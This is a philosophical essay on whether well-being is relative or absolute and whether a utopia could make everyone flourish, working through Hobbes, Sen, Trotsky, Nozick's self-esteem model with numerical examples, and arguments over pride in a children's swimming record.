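# Relative and absolute well-being, and whether a utopia can make everyone fully actualised

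## The objection and the distinctions it depends on

A utopia is an imagined society in which everyone lives well. Most objections to utopias are practical: nobody knows how to build one, and people who tried have often coerced others. A different objection is that no society, however rich or well run, could make all its members flourish, because living well partly means doing better than other people.

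This complaint depends on a distinction between two ways of measuring well-being. Absolute well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person, regardless of how others fare. Relative well-being is how well that life goes compared with other people's lives, measured by rank or by distance from an average. A patient whose toothache stops gains in absolute well-being, whatever happens to other patients. But when a runner rises in rank from fourth to third, another runner drops to fourth.

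A related complaint is that a society which protects everyone from losing will stop improving. Neither complaint has a standard statement. Points from several writers combine into two arguments, though some of these writers raise the points only to reject them.

Argument 1, from standing:

1. How well a person lives depends on that person's standing relative to others.
2. Standing is zero-sum: whatever one person gains, others lose.
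3. Therefore not everyone can be fully well off.

Argument 2, from stagnation:

1. Progress needs competition and risk.
2. Competition and risk produce losers.
3. Therefore a utopia without losers stagnates.

The zero-sum premise is old. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *De Cive* (1651) that if everyone has glory, "no man hath it", because glory, like honour, consists in comparison and in being ahead. He came close to the premise about well-being too, since he thought that every pleasure of the mind is either glory or leads back to it, and that only the pleasures of the senses fall outside. In *Is Happiness Relative?* (1991), the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven described the consequence of such a theory before rejecting the theory itself. If people rate their lives by looking at compatriots of about the same age and class, then "happiness for everybody is impossible", since one person's happiness requires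 another's unhappiness.

The argument from stagnation is less well sourced. *Towards an economics of unhappiness* (2011), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, presents unhappiness as a driver of economic change, including growth. It cites Stefano Bartolini, who argues that people strive for wealth in response to the harm caused by rivalry over social position and the erosion of social ties. On this account, discontent drives growth, which is not quite the same as saying that competition and risk drive it.

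"Loser" can also mean two things in this argument, someone who loses a contest or someone who ends up with a bad life. A utopia has to prevent bad lives, but it can let people lose contests unless losing is enough to make a life bad. Whether it is enough is again the question of standing.

The two arguments are hard to reconcile. If well-being were wholly relative, progress that lifted everyone equally would not change anyone's well-being, and a society that stopped making such progress would forgo no gain in well-being. A critic who counts stagnation as a loss to the people living through it must therefore accept that well-being is at least partly absolute.

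### Median, mean and threshold

Not everyone can be above average, but how many people can be depends on which average is used. The median is the middle score when a group lines up from lowest to highest, and at most half of the group can be above it. The mean is the total divided by the number of people, and all but one can be above it. If nine people score 10 and one scores 0, the mean is 9, and nine of the ten are above it. All ten cannot be above the mean, because their scores would then add up to more than ten times the mean, and the total is always exactly ten times the mean.

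A fixed threshold does not limit how many people can be above it. Say a score of 7 is enough for a good life. If the person at 0 rises to 8, everyone is above the threshold, even though that person still has the lowest score and is still below the mean, which is now 9.8.

We can use the same numbers to define "zero-sum" exactly. Distances from the mean always add up to zero (at first, nine people are 1 above it and one is 9 below), and the ranks of ten people without ties always add up to 55. If well-being were only rank or distance from the mean, no reform could raise the total, though it could still change the spread. In a society of equals, everyone's distance from the mean is zero, so nobody is ahead or behind. The argument from standing therefore works against such a society only if living well requires being ahead of others, since everyone can meet the weaker requirement of not being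 behind.

A standard can move with the group and still be one that everybody meets. *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1983), discusses this in relation to poverty. Some British researchers had written that poverty is likely to persist under a relative definition, because some people will always have below-average incomes. Sen pointed out that under a different relative definition, which counts people as poor if they have less than 60 per cent of the median income, the number of poor people can be zero. If the median is £20,000, the line is £12,000, and everyone can have at least that much.

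Something similar holds within a single life. In *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments*, the psychologist Allen Parducci (1968) proposed that happiness is a negatively skewed distribution, with most values near the top and a few low ones. As Veenhoven describes the theory, people set their neutral point near the middle between the best and the worst they can think of. Someone with nine days at 10 and one at 0 would then set neutral at about 5 and judge nine of the ten days good, even though each judgement is a comparison.

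People who promise abundance tend to name a threshold. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson summarises the promise of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) as productivity gains that could lift all of humanity above the living standard of today's wealthiest nations. It is mathematically possible for everyone to exceed a fixed threshold like this one.

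### What well-being consists in

People can be ahead only if others are behind. Whether well-being is limited in the same way depends on what well-being is. Standing is constitutive of well-being if being ahead is itself part of living well, and causal if being ahead or behind only changes how people feel or how others treat them.

In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Chris Heathwood draws a closely related distinction between things that are good for a person in themselves and things that are good because of what they bring. His test is to imagine that someone gets the thing without any of its usual effects, and ask whether it still seems good for them. A lottery win that is immediately lost in a bad investment seems to be of no benefit, so the value of winning lay in what the money would have done. The same test can be applied to standing. Suppose a woman is the best living player of some game,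 but neither she nor anyone else ever finds out, and the fact brings her nothing. It is hard to see how she is better off than the second-best player, unless she badly wanted to be the best.

That exception matters because the main theories of well-being treat it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* sorts them into hedonist, desire and objective list theories.

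Hedonism is the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, comparison with others matters only through its effects on that balance, such as the pain of coming last. A society that removed this pain would remove all the harm of coming last.

On desire theories, well-being consists in getting what one wants. It can therefore depend on comparison by definition, because some desires are comparative. Everyone who wants to play the violin well can succeed, but if two people both want to be the best violinist in the city, at least one must fail, however wealthy or skilled they become. A desire to be first is the clearest case of constitutive dependence on standing. This dependence is contingent, since it affects only people who have the desire, and only as much as they weigh it against their other desires. Some versions of the theory define well-being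 by the life a person would want if fully informed, and a fully informed person might no longer want to be first.

According to objective list theories, certain things are good for people, and not merely because people enjoy or want them. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples. Whether well-being involves comparison with others depends on what is on the list. The philosopher William Frankena drew up a long preliminary list, which Heathwood reproduces in order to prune it. Most of its entries, from health to aesthetic experience, involve no ranking. But the last entry includes "good reputation, honor, esteem", and honour in Hobbes's sense plainly involves ranking.

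Perfectionism is the view that a good life consists in developing human or personal capacities to a high degree. The encyclopedia treats it as an account of why things belong on an objective list, which is that they perfect human nature. "A high degree" can be measured against a person's own potential, in which case everyone can reach it and other people matter only as teachers, rivals or distractions. It can also be measured against what others achieve, which makes perfectionism comparative by definition. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson take something like the second view of excellence. Sara Protasi, in *The Things We Envy*, quotes them as holding that what counts as excellent depends largely on how others perform, especially those nearby.

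### Judging by comparison, feeling its effects, consisting in it

Writers on this subject often confuse three claims: that people judge their welfare by comparing themselves with others, that these comparisons affect their welfare, and that their welfare consists in how they compare with others. Only the third makes it impossible by definition for everyone to flourish.

The claim about judgement is well supported. Kant, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Envy*, complained that people measure their well-being against other people's instead of by its intrinsic worth. Protasi thinks this habit cannot be eradicated. Similarly, a paediatrician calls a child tall after consulting a chart of other children, and the standard for a good-enough father is far more demanding than it was fifty years ago. But a child's height stays the same when the classmates grow,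 so a relative standard can measure something that is not itself relative.

Veenhoven notes that people also compare their lives with their own past and with their aspirations. These comparisons do not pit people against each other, since everyone can be better off than they were ten years ago. A different worry is that standards rise as conditions improve. Veenhoven replies that these standards govern only part of happiness. He divides a person's overall satisfaction with life into contentment (the sense of getting what one aspires to) and hedonic level (how pleasant one's feelings generally are). Contentment is largely comparative, but hedonic level depends on innate needs, which do not adjust to just any conditions.

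The claim that comparison affects welfare is causal, and Sen offers a useful way to think about it. He separates achieving less than others from achieving absolutely less because one has fallen behind them. His example comes from Adam Smith, who observed that in eighteenth-century England even the poorest respectable person would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. The person needs the shoes because others have them, but only to avoid shame. Everyone can own shoes, so one person can avoid shame without preventing a neighbour from doing the same.

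In Sen's other example, a person may enjoy an uncrowded beach only because others have not heard of it. The visitor wants something absolute, peace and quiet by the sea, but nobody gets it once everybody knows about the beach. So causal dependence can also stand in the way of a utopia, when the cause is something that not everyone can have. Here the obstacle is limited beach space, which more beaches or a booking system might remove. How widely such a cause has an effect also depends on the reference group, the people with whom someone compares themselves.

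The constitutive claim, that standing is part of well-being, is much stronger. Oddly, it implies that a person gains whenever a rival loses something, even if nobody else gets it. The usual criticism, set out in the encyclopedia's entry on envy, is that how well a person's life goes depends on the goods that person has, not on the goods a rival has. The entry adds that the strength of this criticism depends on the theory of well-being behind it, since some subjectivist accounts would count a concern with standing as part of well-being, while most objective accounts exclude it.

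Shared disasters are a worse problem for a purely relative view. Sen mentions the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45, when starvation was widespread. A purely relative measure of poverty can miss such a collapse, because people's relative positions can stay the same when everyone becomes poorer. Sen was writing about poverty, but the same argument applies to well-being. If well-being were wholly relative, a famine that hit everyone equally would make nobody worse off, which is very hard to believe.

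Protasi defends a more careful version of the constitutive claim, on which some of well-being is relative. She argues that much human goodness depends on rank, citing honours, selective degrees and other positional goods, whose value to their owners depends on how much of them others have. She exempts birdsong on a winter morning, the smile of a stranger, and perhaps knowledge and meaning. If she is right, a weaker form of the argument from standing survives. Not everyone can have the most of every good thing, so if "fully well off" means having the maximum, they cannot all be fully well off. It does not follow that anyone has to live less than very well.

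### Doing well and being fully actualised

A utopia in which everyone does well is also different from one in which everyone is fully actualised. Self-actualisation is the development and use of a person's own capacities, and a fully actualised person has completed it. Heathwood treats excellence at worthwhile activities as a separate scale from well-being, and notes that mastering something difficult can mean sacrificing well-being. People in a comfortable society might therefore leave most of their talents undeveloped, while those in a society where everyone had mastered something difficult might be exhausted and unhappy. A perfectionist would reject this separation, since on that view living well consists in developing one's capacities. Full actualisation can also fail for reasons unrelated to rank. Someone with gifts for both surgery and the violin may not have time to perfect both.

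Some of these premises are conceptual and others are matters of fact, so they call for different kinds of case.

| Case | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The revolutionary Leon Trotsky's prediction that ordinary people would rise to the level of geniuses, and the philosopher Robert Nozick's reply that standards would rise with them | Whether people judge themselves by comparison, and whether everyone can think well of themselves |
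| A swimming record | Whether doing better than others is part of what makes an achievement good |
| The psychologist Abraham Maslow's imagined community | Whether everyone in one society can be fully actualised |
| Rising national income and reported happiness | Whether gains that everyone shares cancel out |
| Norwegian tax lists and Kenyan cash transfers | Whether comparison affects well-being, and by how much |
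| The kibbutz, an Israeli communal settlement | Whether progress needs rivalry and risk |
| Chess, Go and mathematics after machines overtook people | Whether an activity keeps its value for people who can no longer be the best at it |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom's AI utopia | Which goods stay zero-sum when material goods are abundant |
| Games and separate communities | Whether a society can offer enough kinds of standing, and enough harmless ways to lose |

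## Trotsky's prediction and Nozick's reply

Leon Trotsky's *Literature and Revolution* (1924) ends with a forecast of what people would become under communism. After learning to plan their economy and move mountains and rivers, they would try to improve themselves through artificial selection and physical and mental training. They would try to bring even their breathing and digestion under conscious control. Eventually the average person would reach the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx, and "above this ridge new peaks will rise".

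This forecast is about absolute level, since Trotsky compared the average person of the future with three people from the past. He did not forecast equality, since some people would be far above the new average and others would therefore have to be below it.

In the same chapter, Trotsky answered a version of the argument from stagnation. Followers of Nietzsche, he said, feared that too much solidarity would turn people into a passive herd. He replied that competition would survive in "a higher and more fertile form". People would fight for their opinions, projects and tastes instead of over markets. They would divide into parties over a giant canal, where to put oases in the Sahara, control of the weather, rival tendencies in music or a chemical hypothesis. Nobody would make a profit or take a bribe, and everyone would want the whole society to succeed, but the struggle would still be dramatic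 and passionate.

Trotsky therefore accepted that progress needs competition, and denied only that the losers must have bad lives. An engineer whose canal design loses the vote still has food and a home, and can use the winning canal. Trotsky offered no evidence on whether people would try as hard with no money at stake. The engineer may also mind losing, since everyone in a society that argues passionately about canals knows whose design lost.

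### Why a society of geniuses might not think well of itself

Fifty years later, Robert Nozick quoted Trotsky's closing lines in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and replied that people who were only as good as Aristotle, Goethe or Marx would not think they were very good and would have "problems of self-esteem". Nozick was arguing against the hope that a society could give everyone self-esteem by making people more equal.

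In one of Nozick's examples, a man in an isolated mountain village can sink 15 jump shots out of 150. Everyone else there can sink only one, so he and his neighbours think he is very good. Then Jerry West, an American professional basketball star, comes along. In another example, a mathematician who works hard and occasionally proves a nice theorem meets a group of people who can quickly settle almost any conjecture he thinks of. Both men conclude that they were never much good. Nozick says this is because there is no standard for doing something well apart from how other people do it, or could do it.

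Psychologists have found a similar pattern in schools, called the big-fish-little-pond effect. Of two equally able students, the one in the stronger class tends to rate their own academic ability lower. According to *Investigating social comparison behaviour in an immersive virtual reality classroom* (2023), researchers have confirmed the effect across grade levels, types of school and countries around the world. This is good evidence that people judge themselves by comparison, though the stronger class lowers only the student's opinion of their ability.

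The words "or could do it" matter to Nozick's claim. If possible performances count, the villager had always been a poor shot by the standard of what people can do, and West only made him aware of it. But by that standard, everyone alive is already a poor thinker compared with the people Trotsky imagined, and this troubles hardly anyone. In practice, self-esteem seems to depend on comparison with people we know about, especially those we meet. Nozick points out that factory workers will find it hard to ignore the success of a former worker who started the factory, but can easily ignore someone who has done more somewhere else.

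It is also unclear whether Trotsky's geniuses would feel bad about themselves or just not feel proud. Nozick notes that nobody takes pride in having an opposable thumb, and that Americans no longer get a sense of worth from being able to read, as people did in societies where few could. He concludes that self-esteem depends on characteristics that distinguish a person from others. But people in a literate society do not feel inferior because they can only read as well as their neighbours. Most never think about it, and those who cannot read are the ones likely to feel ashamed. If everyone were as good as Goethe, people might feel the same way about their genius as they now do about being able to read.

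Someone who can read can follow a recipe or enjoy a novel even if everyone else can read too. Similarly, if everyone reached the level Trotsky predicted, they would lose a source of pride but keep their abilities, and they would live among people who wrote like Goethe. Nozick's reply therefore concerns self-esteem, which is only one part of well-being.

Self-esteem may be an important part of well-being, though. In *Self-Esteem and Competition*, Pablo Gilabert argues that every familiar theory of well-being has room for it. Hedonists can value it because it is pleasant, desire theorists because people want it, and objective list theorists because they can count enjoyment as a good. He also cites psychological evidence that people with self-esteem make plans more confidently and recover better from defeats. If people could get self-esteem only by outdoing others, a utopia would have a problem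 even if the rest of well-being were absolute.

### Can a society reduce envy by removing a difference?

Nozick defines envy by how a person ranks four outcomes. You and another person could both have some talent, only the other person could have it, only you could, or neither of you could. You are envious if you prefer having the talent alone to neither of you having it, but prefer neither of you having it to the other person having it alone. You are competitive if you want to be the only one with the talent and do not care whether both of you have it or neither does.

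If a utopia gives everyone the talent, the envious person no longer has anyone to envy for it. But the talent is then worthless to the competitive person, because its value to them, unlike its value to the envious person, depends entirely on how they compare with others.

Nozick doubts that removing one difference would reduce envy for long. If a society equalised wealth, its members might come to agree that intelligence, good looks, athletic skill or sympathy mattered most, and people who had less of it would feel inferior. He suggests that some simple assumptions might even lead to "a principle of the conservation of envy", but he does not state the assumptions or derive the principle. He also worries that envy could get worse, because if only a few differences remain, many people will find that they do badly on all of them.

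The political theorist Anthony de Jasay thinks this last worry is artificial, because no government could remove enough differences. Even Mao's cultural revolutionaries, he says, barely reduced the range of inequalities in Chinese society. He is just as doubtful that levelling reduces envy. He suggests that inequality may set off envy as a trigger sets off a gunshot, and a smaller trigger does not make a quieter bang. In his example, one hospital patient lies in a crowded ward and another has a luxurious penthouse suite. If the hospital moves the second patient to an ordinary private room, the first may be delighted. But if the second patient had been in the private room from the start, the first might have resented it just as much as the suite. The first patient's pleasure comes from the change, and it may not last once the new arrangement is familiar.

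Neither writer offers data, and both may be right about some people and wrong about others. Nozick proposes a way for everyone to have self-esteem despite their differences. If it works, a society would not need to remove those differences.

### A model in which everyone can come first

Nozick offers a simple model as a framework for discussion, and says that it is not meant as a contribution to psychology. It has four steps:

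1. There are several dimensions, such as basketball or mathematics, on which people differ and which they think valuable. They may disagree about which ones belong on the list.
2. Each person has a factual score on each dimension, such as the number of jump shots they can sink out of 100 from 20 feet.
3. Each person turns these scores into evaluations, from "excellent" to "awful". The evaluation depends on their reference group, on the goals adults gave them as a child, and so on.
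4. Each person gives every dimension a weight, according to how important they think it is, and combines the evaluations into an overall estimate of themselves.

In the simplest version of the last step, people multiply each evaluation by its weight and add up the results. Suppose A scores 9 for music and 3 for football, B scores 3 for music and 9 for football, and both people's evaluations equal these scores. A cares mostly about music, and gives it a weight of 0.8 and football a weight of 0.2. A therefore rates A at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8 and B at 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2. B cares mostly about football and uses the opposite weights, rating B at 7.8 and A at 4.2, so each person ranks themselves first.

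| Weights for music and football | A's rating | B's rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (A's weights) | 7.8 | 4.2 | 12 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 (B's weights) | 4.2 | 7.8 | 12 |

As long as A and B use the same weights, their ratings add up to 12, so one can do better only if the other does worse. When each uses their own weights, their self-ratings add up to 15.6. So even if self-esteem depends entirely on comparison, standing need not be zero-sum, because people may compare themselves on different scales.

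If Trotsky's forecast came true in the same example and everyone gained 10 points on everything, A's rating of A would rise to 17.8 and A's rating of B to 14.2. Both scores would be much higher, but A would still lead by 3.6.

Partial levelling can be worse for self-esteem than no levelling. Suppose a school raises B's music score to 9 and changes nothing else. B now scores 9 on both dimensions, and A's overall ratings are 9 for B and 7.8 for A. A's scores have not fallen, but no set of weights puts A ahead any longer. This is a small version of Nozick's worry that removing a difference can leave someone with nothing to be proud of.

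Some people cannot come first, whatever the weights. If C scores 5 for both music and football, C's rating is always 5. C beats A only if music has a weight below one third, and beats B only if music has a weight above two thirds, so C can never beat both, even though C comes second on each dimension. A better all-rounder, with 7 on both, would come first whenever music's weight was between one third and two thirds. Private weights help people with one outstanding strength much more than they help a mediocre all-rounder.

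The result also depends on how people combine their evaluations. As Nozick notes, some people think they are all right if they do well on one reasonably important dimension. Both A and B could pass that test even if they weighted the dimensions the same way. Others think badly of themselves if they fail on any important dimension, and by that rule neither passes if both dimensions are important to them.

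### How many people are below average at everything?

A weaker test than coming first is whether a person can find any weights that make them better than average. If scores are spread symmetrically, so that the median equals the mean, anyone above the median on at least one valued dimension can pass by giving that dimension enough weight, but someone below the median on all of them cannot.

If ten dimensions are independent, a person's chance of being below the median on all of them is 1 in 1,024, the same as the chance of tossing ten tails in a row. In a population of 8 billion, that is about 7.8 million people.

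Talents are probably not independent. Good health or good schooling, for example, can help with many things at once. Suppose each of a person's ten scores is the sum of a general ability that affects everything and a specific talent for that activity. If both parts vary equally, any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. A specific talent can make up for a shortfall in general ability, so a person is below the median on all ten activities only if their shortfall is larger than every one of their ten specific talents. The shortfall and the ten talents are, mathematically, eleven independent draws from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that it is the shortfall is 1 in 11, which amounts to 727 million people.

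Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, give a formula that covers other correlations. If *n* scores are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then the chance of being on the same given side of the median on all of them is the average value of Φ(*Z*√(ρ/(1−ρ)))ⁿ. Here *Z* is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that another such draw is below *x*. For ten dimensions the results are:

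| Correlation between any two talents | Share below the median on all ten | Number out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.8 million |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 152 | about 50 million |
| 0.3 | about 1 in 27 | about 300 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | 727 million |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 makes the group almost seven times as large. Correlation also limits how much a society can achieve by adding new things to be good at. If talents were independent, 33 dimensions would leave about one person in the world below the median on all of them. With a correlation of 0.5, the share of people below the median on all *n* dimensions is 1 in *n* + 1, so even 100 dimensions would leave 1 person in 101, or about 79 million people, in that position.

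These figures are optimistic because anyone barely above the median at one thing out of ten counts as having a strength, and is assumed to be able to care about that thing more than the other nine. But they are also pessimistic, because people do not usually compare themselves with all 8 billion others. Someone who is below the world median at everything may still be the best singer in the village.

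### Whether other people's weights matter

The economist David Friedman, in *The Economics of Status*, thinks he saw something like Nozick's model at Harvard. Students who were passionate about drama thought they were the most important people at the university and that everyone else was there to be their audience. Students who were passionate about politics thought their friends were there to fill meetings and vote for them. Everyone was at the top of their own status ladder, though Friedman admits he is exaggerating. The blog post *Parallel Status Hierarchies* makes the same point about the finding that most people think they are above-average drivers. If some drivers try to be fast, others safe and others considerate, most could be right by their own standards.

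Both examples conflate self-esteem, a person's own judgement of themselves, with status, a person's rank in the esteem of others. In the model, B's self-rating is 7.8. But if everyone else in town cares mostly about music, they all rate B at 4.2, so B has self-esteem without status.

Henry Farrell (2006), in *Class, Flatus, Parties*, raises this objection against the writer Will Wilkinson, who had argued that new hobbies and subcultures can multiply the dimensions of status without limit. Farrell replies that people also rank the dimensions. A world-class Scrabble player gets little respect from people who don't play competitive Scrabble, while strangers invite a world-class footballer to parties, and both players know this. When readers objected, Farrell accepted that there is no single ranking that everyone agrees on, but maintained that the different rankings are connected. One reader,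 a mathematician, answered that mathematicians know other people think them half crazy and still consider themselves the elite.

The mathematician's reply shows that self-esteem can survive a low rating from outsiders, though it would be harder to sustain if nobody agreed with the mathematician. Gilabert reports that self-esteem comes mainly from feeling effective at what one does and from being recognised by others. Nozick allows for the role of recognition, since he wants people to find dimensions that at least some others also think important.

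Finding such people creates a new difficulty. If people tend to care about what they are good at, those who share B's enthusiasm for football will mostly be good footballers. Suppose B joins a club and meets D, who scores 2 for music and 10 for football. D rates 8.4 by B's own weights, so B is no longer first. The big-fish-little-pond effect has returned because B looked for people who value the same thing.

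*Fragmented status doesn't help*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, generalises the point. When one person moves up within a group, someone else moves down, so status remains zero-sum even if society is split into many groups. According to the post, total status might be higher if all members think their own group is the best, but having more groups probably wouldn't increase it.

This is right within each group, but it understates how much private weights reduce rivalry between groups. If A's music improves by one point, A's rating in B's eyes goes up by only 0.2, because B gives music little weight. If D's football improves by one point, D's rating in B's eyes goes up by 0.8. Most of the remaining rivalry is between people who care about the same thing, and a musician's success does little to lower a footballer's sense of his own standing. The model replaces one large contest with many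 smaller ones, which helps people who would have lost the large one but can do reasonably well in a small one.

Not everyone is free to make that move. Gilabert points out that people acquire their standards through upbringing and early experience, and may find them hard to change. People also need to earn a living, sometimes in jobs that bring them little respect. John Danaher's *The Problem of Self-Esteem* (2019) summarises a related criticism of Nozick that the philosopher Andrew Mason made in 1990. The market does not reward all skills equally, and economic necessity pushes many people into work that does not suit their talents. Someone may therefore never get the chance to take up an activity they would excel at, even if it exists in their society.

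Nozick thought no central authority could create the diversity he wanted. He argued that if a government campaigned to make people care less about wealth, they would start to judge one another by their contributions to the campaign. Later in the book, he proposes a framework that lets people sort themselves into many communities.

### Standards that do not depend on other people

All this assumes that self-esteem is comparative. Nozick admits an exception in a footnote about Timothy Leary, the psychologist who promoted psychedelic drugs. Leary had said his ambition was to be the holiest, wisest and most beneficial man alive, which Nozick finds bizarre. He thinks it makes sense to want to be as wise or as holy as possible, but not to want especially to be wiser or holier than everyone else. The same goes for enlightenment, where how one values the degree one has reached "depends only upon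 it, whatever others are like".

Nozick concludes that the most important things may not lend themselves to comparison, in which case his theory does not hold universally. He plays this down, saying that the exceptions are of limited interest to sociology, though of great personal interest. But they matter more for the question of utopia, because if wisdom and holiness are among the best things in life and nobody's share reduces anyone else's, comparison does not prevent everyone from having a great deal of them. Christopher Morgan-Knapp's *Comparative Pride* (2019) extends the exception to everything a person can properly be proud of, including sporting records.

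In his reply, Mason extends it to ordinary work, using the philosopher Anthony Skillen's example of boat-building. You can tell whether you are any good at building boats by checking whether your boat floats and gets you where you want to go, without looking at anyone else's. Danaher accepts this but adds that once the boat floats, its builder may start to care about other qualities, such as its beauty, and then look at other boats.

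Nozick could answer that building a boat that floats does not by itself show that the builder is skilled. If every ten-year-old could build one, people who did so might be satisfied with their boats without thinking they had any special skill. Similarly, the theorems of Nozick's mathematician are as true as they were before he met the others, but he no longer believes he is unusually good at finding them. Mason's example shows that people can succeed at a task by a standard that has nothing to do with others, but not that they can call themselves talented by such a standard.

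How much this matters depends on which question people ask about themselves. Gilabert distinguishes "Am I amongst the best?" from "Am I good enough?" Only the first has to produce losers. Someone who builds boats to go sailing has a reason to ask the second. But people's standard for "good enough" may depend on what they see around them, even when they judge a boat by something as simple as its speed or the number of leaks.

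### Doing one's best

Mason also suggests that people can take pride in doing something as well as they can. Danaher knows that he will never play golf like Tiger Woods, but he can be proud of playing the best round he can. This would help the people the weighting model leaves out, since someone can be below the median at everything and still do their best.

Nozick anticipated the suggestion. He imagines trying to comfort someone who scores lower than everyone else on every dimension that matters by telling them they have realised more of their potential than most people. He says this brings comparison back, because it ranks people on a new dimension, the proportion of their potential they have realised.

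This is true of the sentence that Nozick imagines, because it contains the words "than most people do". Without those words, the sentence makes no comparison with other people. Suppose one person's highest possible score is 3 and they score 3, while another's is 10 and they score 8. The first has realised all of their potential and the second 80 per cent. If the second person improves to 10, the first has still realised all of theirs. Everyone can reach 100 per cent, but not everyone can be above average.

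Nozick might still ask how anyone could know their potential without looking at other people. Mason answers that looking at other people would not settle it. If one runner finishes ten kilometres in 40 minutes and another in 50, we cannot tell from the times which is closer to their own limit, because the faster runner may have started with more talent. If comparison were the only method, it would be very hard to tell whether anyone had done their best. This argument works only if people can sometimes tell, which Nozick could deny. But the slower runner has other evidence, such as whether their times stopped improving after months of hard training. A coach's experience with other runners may also help, but only as evidence of this runner's limit, which does not change when other runners get faster.

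People do use standards of this kind. *How we compare* (2023), a psychology paper about how people judge their appearance, lists several that researchers have described. Besides comparing themselves with others, people compare themselves with their own past or future, their abilities in other areas, and internal ideals of what they want or ought to be. *Adults have rather stable, yet domain-specific tendencies in social and temporal comparisons* (2026) likewise treats comparison with others and comparison with one's own past as separate tendencies. This evidence counts against the view that every self-assessment is a ranking against other people. It does not show that the private standards arise without social influence, since people may well learn their ideals from parents and teachers.

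Nozick's better reply is that people would stop taking pride in doing their best if everyone did it, just as they stopped taking pride in being able to read. This depends on people's psychology, and having a thumb or knowing the alphabet is not a very close parallel to doing one's best. Nobody has to work for a thumb, and most people learned to read too long ago to remember the effort. Someone who has just finished a first marathon may be proud even among thousands who have done the same.

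Gilabert, who also favours giving people credit for effort relative to ability, sees several other problems. People might compete to be the most hard-working, in what he calls an "effortocracy". The ability to make an effort may depend on personality and upbringing, which nobody chooses. And someone who has tried as hard as possible and failed can no longer say they could have succeeded if they had wanted to. He suggests that people compare themselves with their past selves, which avoids the contest over effort but does not help someone who is getting worse with age.

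He also questions the step from being distinctive to being better. Nozick may be right that self-esteem depends on what sets a person apart, but people can stand out without outranking one another. In a jazz trio, the pianist, the bassist and the drummer each make a different and necessary contribution to the music, and none of them has to be better than the others.

Some self-assessment does not depend on standing out. Isserow (2023) separates self-esteem, which is based on what people achieve or the standards they live up to, from self-respect, which is based on the worth they have simply as persons. The person who scores lowest on every dimension can have as much self-respect as anyone else. Gilabert expects Nozick to object that people would take no more pride in a worth everyone shares than in having a thumb. Gilabert replies that this shared worth needs to supply only some of a person's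 self-esteem, and that it could matter most in times of defeat.

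## A swimming record and the value of doing better than others

People can think well of themselves without outranking anyone, but many still want to win. If winning is good for the winner, apart from the value of performing well, then everyone else must miss out on part of a good life. Morgan-Knapp examines this idea through a children's swimming record. In 2015, ten-year-old Claire Tuggle swam the 200-yard freestyle in 1 minute 58.20 seconds, faster than any American girl aged ten or under had swum it before. She had good reason to be proud of swimming so fast, but the question is whether she also had reason to be proud that no other girl in that group had done so.

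Morgan-Knapp thinks she did not. His objection is that proud winners are mistaken, in much the same way that a belief can be false, not that they have bad manners. When people are proud of themselves for something, they take it to be valuable and themselves to be responsible for it. He imagines a prankster who phones a day-care centre with a fake bomb threat, just before its boiler happens to explode. The prank saves the children, but the prankster has no good reason to be proud of saving them. Morgan-Knapp argues that pride in a record is mistaken on both counts, because Tuggle was not responsible for the other girls being slower, and their being slower added nothing of value to her swim.

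### Is a winner responsible for winning?

Tuggle trained for two hours a day, four days a week, so she can take credit for her speed. But her swim was a record only because no other girl of her age had swum as fast, and she had no part in the other girls' times, which depended on their own choices, parents, genes and opportunities. A swimmer who soaped her rivals' starting blocks would be responsible for their slowness, but she would have little reason to be proud of it.

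Cathy Mason (not the Andrew Mason who replied to Nozick) replies in *Responsibility and Comparative Pride* (2020) that this misdescribes what a record-holder is proud of. Tuggle can be proud of being faster than the others, rather than of a combination of two facts, her own speed and everyone else's slowness. Being faster than the others is a property of her own swim, just as being taller than her brother would be a property of her own body. She can also pursue it as a goal by following her rivals' times and training until she beats them, whereas nobody can work towards a surprise inheritance from an unknown relative, one of Morgan-Knapp's examples of something a person cannot take credit for.

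Cathy Mason also argues that Morgan-Knapp's reasoning would rule out all pride in achievements. Physical advantages, good coaching and luck may help explain why Tuggle beat the other girls, but they also help explain why she swam 1:58.20. Morgan-Knapp could answer that Tuggle contributed to her own time but not to the other girls' times. He would find it harder to answer a comparison in one of Cathy Mason's footnotes. Jumpers can take credit for clearing a fence even though their success depends on its height, which is not up to them.

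The fence example shows that people can be responsible for winning, but not that winning adds anything to the performance. Someone who jumps 1.5 metres has jumped equally well whether the fence was 1.2 or 1.4 metres high. Similarly, Tuggle's 1:58.20 would have set the record if the best time by any other girl had been 1:59, but not if it had been 1:57, and it would have been just as good a swim in either case.

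### What other people's slowness adds

Morgan-Knapp makes a similar point by changing Tuggle's date of birth. If she had been born prematurely and had turned eleven shortly before the race, she would have swum in exactly the same way and in the same time. But she would not have set a record, or even ranked among that year's top 100 in her age group. He thinks it obvious that her swim would have been worth just as much.

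A critic could reply that this only shows that age limits are arbitrary, so Morgan-Knapp sets the record aside and asks which slower children could have made Tuggle's swim more valuable by being slower. Some were physically incapable of matching her, and beating them is no more admirable than outrunning a toddler. Some had no good coach or could not afford pool time. Others did not try, and beating them is a hollow victory. Morgan-Knapp knew this even as a child, when he was the best in the world at a game he had invented that involved throwing a ball against the garage. The remaining children had the ability, opportunity and determination but were unlucky, perhaps because they fell off a skateboard the day before the race. None of these reasons for being slower makes Tuggle's swim any better.

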